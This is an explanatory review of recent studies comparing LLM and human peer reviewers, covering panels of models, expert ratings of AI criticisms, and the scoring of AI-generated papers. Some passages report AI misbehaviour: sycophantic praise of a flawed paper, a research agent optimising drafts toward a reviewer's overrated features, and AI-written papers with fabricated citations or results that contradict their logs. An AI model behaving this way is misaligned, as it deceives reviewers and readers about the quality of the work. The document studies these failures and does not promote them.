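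The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. GPT-5.1's scores averaged 7.3 and Claude's averaged 6.1, while human reviewers' averaged 4.3, so a panel of the two models would have scored 2.4 points above the human average. This score comparison appears to come from the simulation.

The two models' scores correlate at 0.49, much more than they would if the models agreed only because both recognized the quality that humans recognize. Given Huang and Zhou's reliability of 0.33 for a single ICLR reviewer's score, a model that correlates at 0.15 with such scores would correlate at about $0.15/\sqrt{0.33} = 0.26$ with the judgment that human reviewers share. Two models with only that judgment in common would correlate at $0.26^2$, or 0.07. Most of their agreement would then come from something that human reviewers don't share.

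With only 60 papers, the true correlation with humans could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4, and at the top of that range a shared sense of quality could account for most of the agreement between models. In Fichtl and colleagues' similar-sized sample from the same conference, GPT-5's correlation with humans was 0.62. The 0.15 figure is therefore a poor guide to LLM reviewers in general.

Models that agree with each other aren't necessarily wrong, since they might notice real merits that people miss. To see which scores were more informative, Baumann and colleagues used human and AI review scores separately to predict the conference's decisions on 8,015 papers that had both. The average human score had an AUC of 0.822, and the average AI score had an AUC of 0.710.

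Some of that gap arises because the human average covers more reviews, and an average over more reviews predicts better even if each review is no better. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, so if the AI-generated ones were spread evenly, a paper with both kinds would have had about 2.5 human reviews and 1.4 AI-generated ones. A rough correction for this, again using the reliability of 0.33, lowers the human AUC to about 0.77 and removes nearly half of the gap. The AI-generated reviews also came from people who had agreed to review the papers themselves, and some of these people may have let a model write the text but chosen the score on their own. The result is therefore better evidence about how reviewers use AI than about how well a model would score papers by itself.

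### Similar reviews

Baumann and colleagues also compared the text of the reviews. They converted each review into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, and measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a paper $p$ with $m$ reviews $r_1,\dots,r_m$, the average over all pairs is

$$\mathrm{IntraSim}(p) = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(r_i,r_j)$$

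In the simulation, the average similarity between reviews of the same paper was 0.811 for human reviews and 0.882 for AI reviews. The difference was larger between reviews of different papers, where the average was 0.470 for human reviews, 0.553 for Claude's and 0.646 for GPT-5.1's. Some of the similarity between AI reviews came from repeated phrasing. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

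The effect was much smaller among the real ICLR reviews. AI-generated reviews of different papers had a similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the rest. The simulation used a single prompt, while real reviewers presumably used many prompts and models. Some of the reviews labeled as human may also have been written with help from AI, which would hide part of the difference.

Vectors reflect style as well as substance, so two reviews with similar vectors can still criticize different things. But the gap widened when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions, so standard phrasing in the summaries can't explain all of it. Finding out whether models overlook the same flaws requires comparing the criticisms themselves.

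### A committee of eight models

Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, assembled panels of up to eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi. They tested the panels on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. They compared the models' judgments with the recorded human ones at each stage, from the first reviews to the area chair's decision.

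Individual models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, and Kimi K3 did best. Many of these papers' reviews have been public for years, so some models may have seen them in training, but the result is consistent with the better results from ICLR 2026.

Together, the eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. The variance formula shows how much a larger panel would help. Dividing one reviewer's error variance by the panel's gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

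$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If each model is as accurate as one human and human errors are independent, an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of 2.4 to 3.0 for eight models implies a $\rho$ of 0.33 to 0.24. As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about three to four people. Human errors are somewhat correlated too, and allowing for that raises the implied $\rho$ but doesn't change this limit.

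For scoring, that is still useful, since eight model reviews cost very little.

The models' omissions are harder to work around. Even when pooled, the eight reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. If each model caught 30% of them independently, eight models together would miss only 6%. A program that combines the reviews also cannot recover a point that no model raised.

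These omissions aren't all mistakes, since some of the human criticisms were presumably trivial or wrong. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) notes that the main measure gave the models no credit for problems only they raised, and that it relied on automated matching, which the researchers checked against human annotations. A second group of human reviewers would also miss many of the first group's points. Still, given this result, eight models' failure to report a serious flaw is weak evidence that a paper has none.

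### When the models read each other's reviews

Conference reviewers read each other's reviews and can change their minds, for example when a colleague points out a broken proof they missed. Newsroom America reports that when the models read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores. Wei and colleagues found that the models' shared errors persisted through the authors' replies, the discussion and the final decision.

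So the discussion reduced differences that simple averaging would have handled anyway. It may also do harm, because disagreement between the first reviews is a useful sign that a person should look at the paper, and it is lost once the models converge.

Agreement among the models that made the final decisions was no more reliable. In a separate experiment, nine models acted as area chairs. All nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. If nine judges each differed from the conference 30% of the time, independently of one another, all nine would differ from it on about one paper in 50,000. After reading the AI reviews, all nine models accepted one paper that the conference had rejected, but most of them rejected it after reading the human reviews.

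The comparison between 11.2% and 5.8% favors the human reviews because the real area chairs based their decisions on those same reviews. It therefore doesn't prove that the AI reviews were less accurate about the papers' merits. Even so, a screening program that treated a unanimous vote as almost certainly correct would be badly overconfident.

Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None made the models' judgments independent while also improving the panel's scores. They conclude that AI reviews are useful for raising concerns but that a panel shouldn't score papers without a person involved.

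### Choosing the members of a panel

Models can differ a lot in severity. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles already published in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. The outcome of a majority vote among models like these depends mostly on how many of them are strict, so each model needs to be calibrated separately before the votes are combined. Mixing strict and lenient models doesn't make their errors independent, because models that differ in severity can still share blind spots.

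Shared errors do the most damage when a research system uses the panel to pick its best papers. Suppose the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the panel is the earlier example of eight models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. The panel's error variance is then 2.25 and the variance in quality is 1, so on average $2.25/(2.25+1)$, or 69%, of the winner's lead in score over a typical candidate is error. With eight independent reviewers, it would be 33%. Generating more candidates raises the winner's score but doesn't change these shares. If the system trains on the winners, it learns to write papers that the whole panel overrates.

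## Experts' judgments of AI-written reviews

Most of a review consists of specific criticisms, which scores and decisions leave out. Two reviewers can give a paper the same score for unrelated reasons, and one of them may have misread it. Several studies in 2026 had people judge the content of the reviews, and LLM reviewers did much better in these studies than in comparisons of scores.

### Rating one criticism at a time

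*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study. It used 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, for which both the original manuscripts and the human reviews are public. Three models from late 2025 reviewed the original manuscripts. They could open the supplementary files and code, run commands, and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 human and AI criticisms of papers in their own subfields.

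The scientists first judged whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it had any significance, they then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism counted as "fully positive" if it was correct, well supported and rated 2 for significance. For each paper, the scientists also picked the best and worst of up to three human reviewers.

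| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

All three models made incorrect criticisms about twice as often as the best human did, but their correct criticisms were more significant. GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human in the last column is statistically significant, but the other two models' scores are not significantly different from that human's.

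The study probably helped the models here by limiting them to five criticisms per paper. Human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8. A limit makes reviewers leave out small points, which lower the fully positive rate. For example, a human who lists three serious problems and six typos gets 33%, while a model that lists only the three serious problems gets 100%. Kim and colleagues, however, call the limit a stricter bar for AI.

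The top-rated human reviewers received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259, or about 5.0 and 2.4 each time a scientist rated a paper. A higher limit on the number of criticisms might have closed this gap. When Kim and colleagues later let the newer GPT-5.4 make up to 15 criticisms, it made about seven per paper, and an LLM judge found no drop in their quality.

When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one for 48.6% of papers, and at least as good as the worst human one for 73.4%. The first result is still strong for the model, because the scientists had picked the best human review after reading them all.

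These ratings are noisy. A second scientist rated the criticisms of 27 papers, and the two agreed on correctness 86% of the time. But they considered most criticisms correct, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. On significance they agreed 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31. Averages over hundreds of criticisms can still be informative, as long as the raters don't share a bias for or against AI. The raters probably knew which criticisms came from models, because those had a distinctive format of quotations and comments.

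### New criticisms and repeated ones

About 26% of the models' criticisms did not match anything in the human reviews of the same paper. The scientists considered 82% of these correct, about the same share as for the models' other criticisms, but rated a slightly smaller share highly significant (58% against 64%).

The models also missed many of the criticisms that human reviewers made. Together, the three models commented on the part of the paper that a human criticism addressed in 83% of cases, but they made the same criticism only 46% of the time. They missed about two in five even of the human criticisms that the scientists rated fully positive. The committee of eight models missed a similar share of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised at machine-learning conferences.

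Reviews by different models shared criticisms much more often than reviews by different people did. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper, and counted a match when both made the same complaint about the same thing. About 21% of the pairs from two models matched, compared with 3% of the pairs from two humans.

Those percentages understate how similar two AI reviews are, because longer reviews produce more pairs of criticisms. Two human reviews of average length form about 77 pairs, of which 3%, or two or three, match, so about a quarter of one person's criticisms also appear in the other's review. Two AI reviews with 4.2 criticisms each form about 18 pairs, of which 21%, or nearly four, match. If each criticism matches only one other, the two lists are almost the same. The limit of five criticisms may have increased the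 overlap by pushing every model toward the most obvious problems. Even so, an author who got three AI reviews instead of three human ones would lose much of the variety.

### Recurring mistakes

The scientists left 260 comments about the models' weaknesses, which Kim and colleagues sorted into 16 kinds. The most common, with 54 comments, was treating a field's normal practice as a defect. A GPT-5.2 review criticized a particle physics paper for giving too little detail about its simulations and fitted parameters for outsiders to reproduce the result. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. Another 46 were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

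In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that a paper contained something a model had called missing. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, criticized a study of future air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine particles there. The paper included a calibration procedure for this bias, with its own equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to models losing details when they summarize files that no longer fit in their working memory.

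A human author can quickly dismiss a reviewer's irrelevant demand, but an AI research system that revises its own papers might follow it and use its limited compute on an experiment that no expert would ask for.

The models were strongest at tedious work. Of 132 favorable comments, 45 praised their checks of statistics and methods, and 28 praised them for reading the code. In a paper on using neural networks to compute wavefunctions, GPT-5.2 compared an equation in the text with the algorithm and the code, and found that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the authors had used. No other reviewer had checked this. The expert was impressed and admitted to rarely reading code because it takes so long.

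### Paid experts against Claude

Ordinary reviewers are unpaid and often rushed, so a model could outperform them without being very good. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) uses a harder comparison, with 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to review faculty members' drafts before submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

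Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every manuscript twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with web search and a prompt written for it. GPT-5.5, which comes from a different developer, then compared the AI reviews with the human ones. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human one every time. In separate comparisons of seven areas, including methods, framing and sources, King and Worthington found that the AI review won at least 87% of the time. For the overall ranking, GPT-5.5 saw only the two reviews, so it couldn't tell whether a criticism was true. When it also had the manuscript, the AI reviews still won at least 132 of 134 pairs, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts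 in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026).

To test whether LLM judges simply prefer LLM prose, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and, separately, compared only reviews of similar length. As Turner notes, the AI reviews kept their advantage both times, so style and length can't explain most of it. These checks don't rule out that GPT-5.5 and Claude share an idea of what makes a good review. If both favor reviews that comment on every aspect of a paper, GPT-5.5 will prefer Claude's review whatever its style.

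Kim and colleagues' work gives a reason to worry about AI judges. In a benchmark they built, a model replaces the scientists and rates criticisms by the same three standards. The model rated 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, compared with 60% for the scientists. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 53% and 50%. The two reviewers were therefore 36 points apart when the model judged them and 10 points apart when scientists did, even though Kim and colleagues found that models agree with a scientist on individual ratings about as often as another scientist does.

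Three former editors of leading journals provided the better evidence. Each compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing that AI had written any of them, and together they preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. With so few judgments, the true rate could be from about 70% to 95%, or in a wider range if the editors judged the same pairs.

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects objections to the study. One is that a model came up with the areas for comparison, and nobody checked them against areas chosen by people. That could affect the results for each area, but not the editors' overall preferences. A more serious objection is that the editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects. An editor from outside the field can see that a review is clear, thorough and constructive, but may not notice that it demands something nobody in the field does. Such demands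 were the most common mistake that Kim and colleagues' scientists found.

The two studies also differ on accuracy. King and Worthington found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no fabricated sources, whereas Kim and colleagues' models made more errors than the top-rated human. The difference may be due to improvements in the newer model, or to the papers and the way each study checked for errors. King and Worthington compared claims with the manuscript, while Kim and colleagues asked specialists whether the criticism was right.

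Smaller studies conflict too. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* manuscripts in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In another study, of 40 cardiology manuscripts, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from models rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

### AI reviews for a whole conference

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) tried AI reviews on a much larger scale. For its 2026 conference, it added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that producing the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

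The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to check mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticized it and revised it. The organizers gave these reviews no score or recommendation, and every paper still had at least two human reviewers in the first round.

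In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, authors, reviewers and chairs rated their agreement with statements about individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents rated AI reviews better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (by 0.61). They rated AI reviews worse for overemphasizing minor issues (by 0.38) and for making technical errors of their own (by 0.22).

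These averages may overstate the AI reviews' advantage. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate reviews more harshly than other people do, this lowers the human average more than the AI average. Authors whose papers were rejected also had more reason to resent the human reviews, since only those came with a score. The AI reviews' advantage was larger among authors than among reviewers and chairs, who had less at stake.

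Reviewers and chairs found the AI reviews a useful addition. About 47% agreed that the AI had found something a person would have struggled to find, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review changed their view of the paper, perhaps because the AI reviews mostly raised secondary points or because people had already made up their minds.

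### A preferred review can miss the decisive flaw

None of these studies tested whether the reviewer found a paper's fatal flaw. All 82 papers in Kim and colleagues' study later appeared in *Nature* or a related journal, so few can have had one. RapidPeer asks its experts to give comprehensive, constructive help with a revision rather than to look for a fatal flaw. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the revised papers were better.

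The fully positive rate doesn't count omissions. In the earlier example, an AI-generated paper contained placeholder numbers from a crashed experiment. A reviewer that made five sound criticisms of its statistics and literature review would score 100% even if it never noticed the crash, while a human reviewer who wrote "these results can't be real" and added two quibbles about wording would score 33%. A judge who didn't know about the crash might well prefer the longer, more polite review.

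Harsh reviewers don't necessarily catch more flaws. The four models in Hamroun's study recommended major revision or rejection in 76% of their reviews of published articles, but the best of them caught only 60.5% of the flaws planted in those articles.

People wrote the papers in all these studies, or at least submitted them as their own, so reviewers could mostly assume the experiments had happened as described and comment on framing, missing comparisons and clarity. The reviewer of an AI-generated paper first needs to establish that they did. Models will read code, which could be an advantage here, but King and Worthington's reviewer had only the manuscript, and AAAI's worked from the submitted paper.

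### Why good reviews can come with bad scores

GPT-5 can write good reviews and still score papers inaccurately. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI used GPT-5 to generate reviews, which people preferred to human ones on most criteria. Verma also had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference that accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. GPT-5 accepted nearly two thirds of the manuscripts, and four of the other models accepted almost all of them. GPT-5's scores were also inflated in Fichtl and colleagues' sample, where its reviews were more than seven times as long as human ones.

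Criticism and scoring require different knowledge. A reviewer can often check a criticism against the paper itself, one point at a time. To give a score, it must decide how much each problem matters and how the paper compares with others. In a simplified model, a reviewer starts from some score $a$ and subtracts a penalty $w_j$ for each problem it finds:

$$s = a - \sum_j w_j$$

Suppose $a$ is 8. One paper has six small problems that should each lower its score by half a point, so it deserves a 5. Another has a single fatal problem that should lower its score by five points, so it deserves a 3. A reviewer that correctly identifies all seven problems but subtracts one point for each gives the first paper a 2 and the second a 7, so the worse paper gets the higher score.

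Calibration can correct a wrong $a$, but wrong penalties are harder to correct because their effect depends on which problems a paper has. The evidence suggests that models get both $a$ and the penalties wrong. Verma's models had no target acceptance rate, and a model that reads one paper at a time has no information about how strong the competing papers are. The complaints about minor issues at AAAI and about field norms in Kim and colleagues' study suggest that the penalties are wrong too.

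Models may also be poor at judging whether sound work is important. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on papers from two finance meetings. A score one standard deviation higher went with a 44% higher chance of publication in one of the top three finance journals within two years. But all the predictive value came from the model's judgments of correctness and exposition, and none from its judgments of originality and significance. Instructions to weigh importance didn't help. A reviewer like this can improve a paper's methods without being able to judge whether the paper deserves a place at a competitive conference.

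In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only to find problems that threaten a paper's main claims, rather than to imitate human scores. They rewarded it both for the share of its criticisms that were sound and substantive and for the share of known serious problems it found, so it couldn't do well by making a few safe points. It outperformed much larger frontier models on held-out ICLR papers.

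GPT-5.4 graded 23,215 criticisms by people and models and labeled 45% as not clearly sound, whereas Kim and colleagues' scientists rejected only 8% to 21%, depending on the reviewer. In a check on 226 criticisms, GPT-5.4's labels agreed with those of three experts (correlation 0.62) about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.60). The reward for finding serious problems relies on a list of known problems from human reviewers and GPT-5.2, so it gives the model no credit for finding a flaw that all of them missed.

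## AI-generated papers scored by both models and human experts

Experts and LLM reviewers have rarely scored the same AI-generated papers. In most cases where they have, the model's scores were higher, but the size of the gap depends on the model. Some of the experts could also check code and logs that the model was not given.

### Agents4Science 2025

Agents4Science was an online conference in October 2025 that required every paper to have an AI system as its first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete submissions. Three models reviewed every paper and scored it from 1 to 6 under the NeurIPS 2025 guidelines.

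The organizers first calibrated the models on anonymized ICLR papers from 2022 and 2025. They compared the models' scores with the human averages and kept revising the instructions to raise the correlation. All three models then used the same prompt.

| Model | Average score, 253 papers | Mean absolute difference from the human expert, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
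| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The highest and lowest averages are almost two points apart. Calibration didn't prevent this gap because the organizers tuned the prompt for correlation, which doesn't depend on how high the scores are overall. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that a later version of Gemini was also the most lenient of three models on ICLR 2026 submissions, so its leniency isn't specific to AI-generated papers.

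The models' scores for the same paper often differed widely too. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026), an analysis of the public reviews, found a gap of at least three points between the highest and lowest LLM scores on 49% of papers. One paper got a 1 from GPT-5 and a 6 from Gemini. Yet every LLM review listed a confidence of 5 out of 5, while the human reviewers averaged 3.5.

### Only the top papers reached an expert

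Human experts scored only the 79 papers whose three LLM scores averaged 4.0 or more. The experts didn't see the LLM reviews, so their judgments were independent. Because no expert scored the other 174 papers, the results can't show how many good papers the models missed or how well LLM and expert scores would agree across the full range of quality.

The cutoff also distorts the differences in the table, because choosing papers with high scores favors papers that the models overrated. This probably affected Gemini most. GPT-5 never gave a score above 4, and a paper that got a 3 from both GPT-5 and Claude needed a 6 from Gemini to qualify. Gemini's average error across all 253 papers could therefore be well below 2.73.

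GPT-5's small error is also hard to interpret. If Gemini gave nearly all of the 79 papers a 6, its average difference of 2.73 implies that the experts' scores averaged about 3.3. If those scores had a standard deviation of a little over one point, a program that gave every paper a 3 would have about the same error as GPT-5.

*Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* argues that the three-model average was effectively Gemini's score, because the two correlated at about 0.9. That goes too far. The models' scores correlated with each other at 0.48 on average, so if all three had the same spread, each would correlate with the average at

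$$\sqrt{\frac{1+2\times 0.48}{3}} = 0.81$$

Gemini had more influence on the ranking because its scores were more spread out. Its higher average score didn't affect the ranking, but it let more papers pass the fixed cutoff.

The written reviews illustrate the difference in scores. Gemini called one submission a "groundbreaking paper that is technically flawless, rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful." The human expert suspected that the experiments on its three datasets were unfinished, or that "only the positive results were cherry-picked for presentation."

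The models also found real errors. All three flagged that one paper contradicted itself about its main biomarker, and one identified a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. James Zou, one of the organizers, says in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that AI is best at finding such checkable inconsistencies and weaker at judging novelty and significance, where it can border on sycophancy.

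### Human reviews of FARS papers

The largest set of human judgments is of papers written by FARS, the Fully Automated Research System, built by the company Analemma. In its first public run, FARS wrote 166 machine-learning papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each, and Analemma released all of them. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* 282 human reviews covering 140 of the papers.

Fifty-five volunteers, mostly PhD students, reviewed papers they chose in their own areas. All had reviewed before. The panel was not fully independent, because two of the named reviewers also co-wrote the FARS paper.

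The review form followed ICLR 2026's. Reviewers gave an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, with 6 as the acceptance threshold, and scored soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4. Analemma adapted the standards to suit the system. Reviewers were not to penalize short papers, and a rigorous experiment that refuted its hypothesis counted as a contribution.

The reviewers also had each paper's code, experiment logs and raw outputs, which most conference reviewers do not have. The form required them to check the paper against these artifacts for eight kinds of integrity problem, such as nonexistent references, results that contradict the logs, and methods that differ from the code. They were to flag a violation only for deception or a contradiction with the artifacts, and to count ordinary flaws in method as weaknesses.

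The average rating was 3.17. Reviewers gave a 0 in 8% of reviews, a 2 in 43%, a 4 in 31% and a 6 in 18%, and nobody gave an 8 or a 10. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, two averaged 6.

Presentation had the highest of the narrower scores (2.46), compared with 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. The overall rating correlated at 0.74 with contribution but only 0.45 with presentation, so the reviewers do not seem to have simply rewarded good writing.

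Reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers, or 27.9%. Two thirds of all the papers had several reviewers, but only 47 reviews contained a flag, so at most eight papers had flags from more than one reviewer. Some reviewers probably missed problems that others found, so the true share may be higher, although reviewers may also have disagreed about what counted as a violation.

Reviewers reported using an LLM for 74.5% of the reviews, mostly to polish the language or to summarize. A summary can influence what a reviewer notices, so these scores are not a purely human reference. Any effect probably brought the human scores closer to an LLM reviewer's.

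### The same papers under an LLM reviewer

Tang and colleagues also ran the FARS papers through the Stanford Agentic Reviewer (SAR), a public tool that reads a manuscript and searches for related work. Its developers trained it to mimic ICLR 2025 scores. According to the tool's website, *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with one human reviewer's, compared with 0.41 between two humans. Agreement between human reviewers is a modest standard, and it may be lower before authors and reviewers discuss a paper. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 between individual reviewers' initial scores at ICLR 2026.

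| | SAR | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| FARS papers scored | 165 | 140 |
| Average rating | 5.00 | 3.23 |
| Papers averaging 6 or more | 1.8% | 11.4% |
| Same, among papers with at least two human reviews | not applicable | 2.1% |

SAR's average score is 1.8 points higher than the human average, but SAR gave fewer papers a passing score. Most of the difference in passing scores comes from papers with only one human review. SAR's scores also vary much less. On a sample of 102 FARS papers, their standard deviation was 0.62, compared with about 1.7 for individual human ratings. Subtracting 1.8 points from every SAR score would make the averages match but leave even the best papers far below the passing threshold.

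SAR's scores are also compressed on human-written papers. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on 200 ICLR 2025 papers. Human reviewers gave accepted papers an average of 6.54 and rejected papers 5.02, a gap of 1.52 points. SAR's averages were 5.59 and 5.34, a gap of 0.25. If its scores are roughly normally distributed, its AUC for separating accepted from rejected papers is only about 0.60.

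A straight line through those averages predicts SAR's score for papers that humans rate 3.23, the average for FARS:

$$5.34 - \frac{0.25}{1.52}\,(5.02-3.23) \approx 5.05$$

The actual average was 5.00. SAR may therefore be no more generous to AI-generated papers than to human-written papers of the same quality. The calculation is crude because it extends a line from two averages well beyond the data, and the human scores come from slightly different scales. The relationship also can't be linear throughout, since 71 papers from an early version of the AI Scientist received an average of only 2.29 from SAR. Still, a reviewer whose scores span a narrower range than human scores will seem to inflate the scores of any group of fairly weak papers, whoever wrote them.

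The human reviewers' access to code and logs could also explain part of the gap. A reviewer who discovers an invented result will lower the rating, but SAR doesn't have access to the evidence. Comparing averages doesn't show whether SAR and the human reviewers preferred the same papers. Tang and colleagues find it reassuring that the two measures "agree in direction," because FARS had the highest SAR score of any system and its human ratings were higher than most of the other systems' SAR scores. But no human panel rated the other systems' papers, so this is little evidence that SAR ranked the systems correctly.

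### How often an LLM reviewer accepts AI-generated papers

Zhang and colleagues also had three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, write 117 papers in 13 areas of computer science. SAR doesn't give a decision, so the researchers read its reviews and labeled each one an acceptance or a rejection.

| Papers | Average SAR score | Share SAR would accept |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 5.59 | 76% |
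| ICLR 2025, rejected | 5.34 | 52% |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 41% |
| FARS | 5.06 | 22% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 5% |

Two of the researchers then inspected each of the agents' 117 papers together with its code and concluded that none met the standard of a top conference. If they are right, SAR would falsely accept about 20% of these papers overall, ranging from 5% of Kimi Code's to 41% of Claude Code's.

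SAR's false-accept rate on human-written papers that ICLR had rejected was 52%, so these AI-generated papers were easier to reject. But its false-accept rate on AI-generated papers was much higher for the agent whose papers looked best. An error rate measured on one research system may therefore not hold for another, or for the same system after an upgrade.

The human verdict isn't equivalent to a blind conference decision, because the researchers could see SAR's reviews and focused on integrity rather than novelty.

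### Three smaller comparisons

*Agent Laboratory* (2025), an older system, has the largest gap between human and automated scores on a ten-point scale. Ten PhD students each reviewed three papers from a set of 15 that the system generated, and their scores averaged 3.8. The automated reviewer's scores averaged 6.1, slightly above the average for papers accepted at NeurIPS. This reviewer was adapted from the AI Scientist's early reviewer, which had matched ICLR 2022 decisions 65% of the time, about as often as human reviewers match each other.

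The reviewer was nearly as accurate as humans on human-written papers, but its scores for AI-generated papers were off by 2.3 points. One likely reason is that Agent Laboratory used the reviewer's scores while revising its drafts, which favors whatever the reviewer overrates.

*AiraXiv* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result from the 2025 International Conference on AI Scientists, where 82 of the 114 submissions were AI-generated. Three AI reviewers scored each paper before a human expert made the decision. The combined AI score correlated with the decisions at 0.43 and had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 for the Automated Reviewer on ICLR papers.

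The experts may have read the AI reviews, which would raise the agreement. The calculation also appears to include the 32 human-written papers. These got higher AI scores, and 50% of them were accepted, compared with 32% of the AI-generated papers, so part of the AUC may come from distinguishing the two groups rather than from identifying the best AI-generated papers. Even so, this is the best evidence that LLM scores can be informative about AI-generated papers.

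In the third case, *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026) reports that a human reviewer gave five AI-generated bioinformatics papers an average of 7.0 out of 10, while an LLM reviewer gave them 7.39. But the human reviewer noted missing figures and fabricated or empty citation markers in the two weakest papers. The human scores are a weak standard for judging the LLM reviewer because they come from one lenient person and cover only five papers.

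### The AI Scientist's workshop test

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the AI Scientist's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results and unexpected difficulties in deep learning. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The organizers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated but not which ones.

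One of the three papers got scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with all three, but the organizers said they would very likely have accepted it otherwise. The other two did not reach the threshold.

The researchers had chosen these papers from 161 ideas and 37 drafts, after checking that the code ran and implemented the idea, so the papers were not typical of the system's output. The result shows that the AI Scientist could sometimes produce a paper good enough for a workshop, but it doesn't show how often the system could do so.

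Yamada and colleagues also reviewed the three papers themselves and judged that one was good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference. The successful paper tested whether penalizing large changes between successive steps of a neural network's input would help it solve new arithmetic problems, and found that it did not. The researchers criticized it for never explaining why the penalty should help. The paper also credited the wrong source with inventing the type of network it used.

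The method description was so unclear that readers might think the penalty applied to the network's internal states rather than to its inputs. One workshop reviewer made this mistake in the summary of a review that recommended acceptance.

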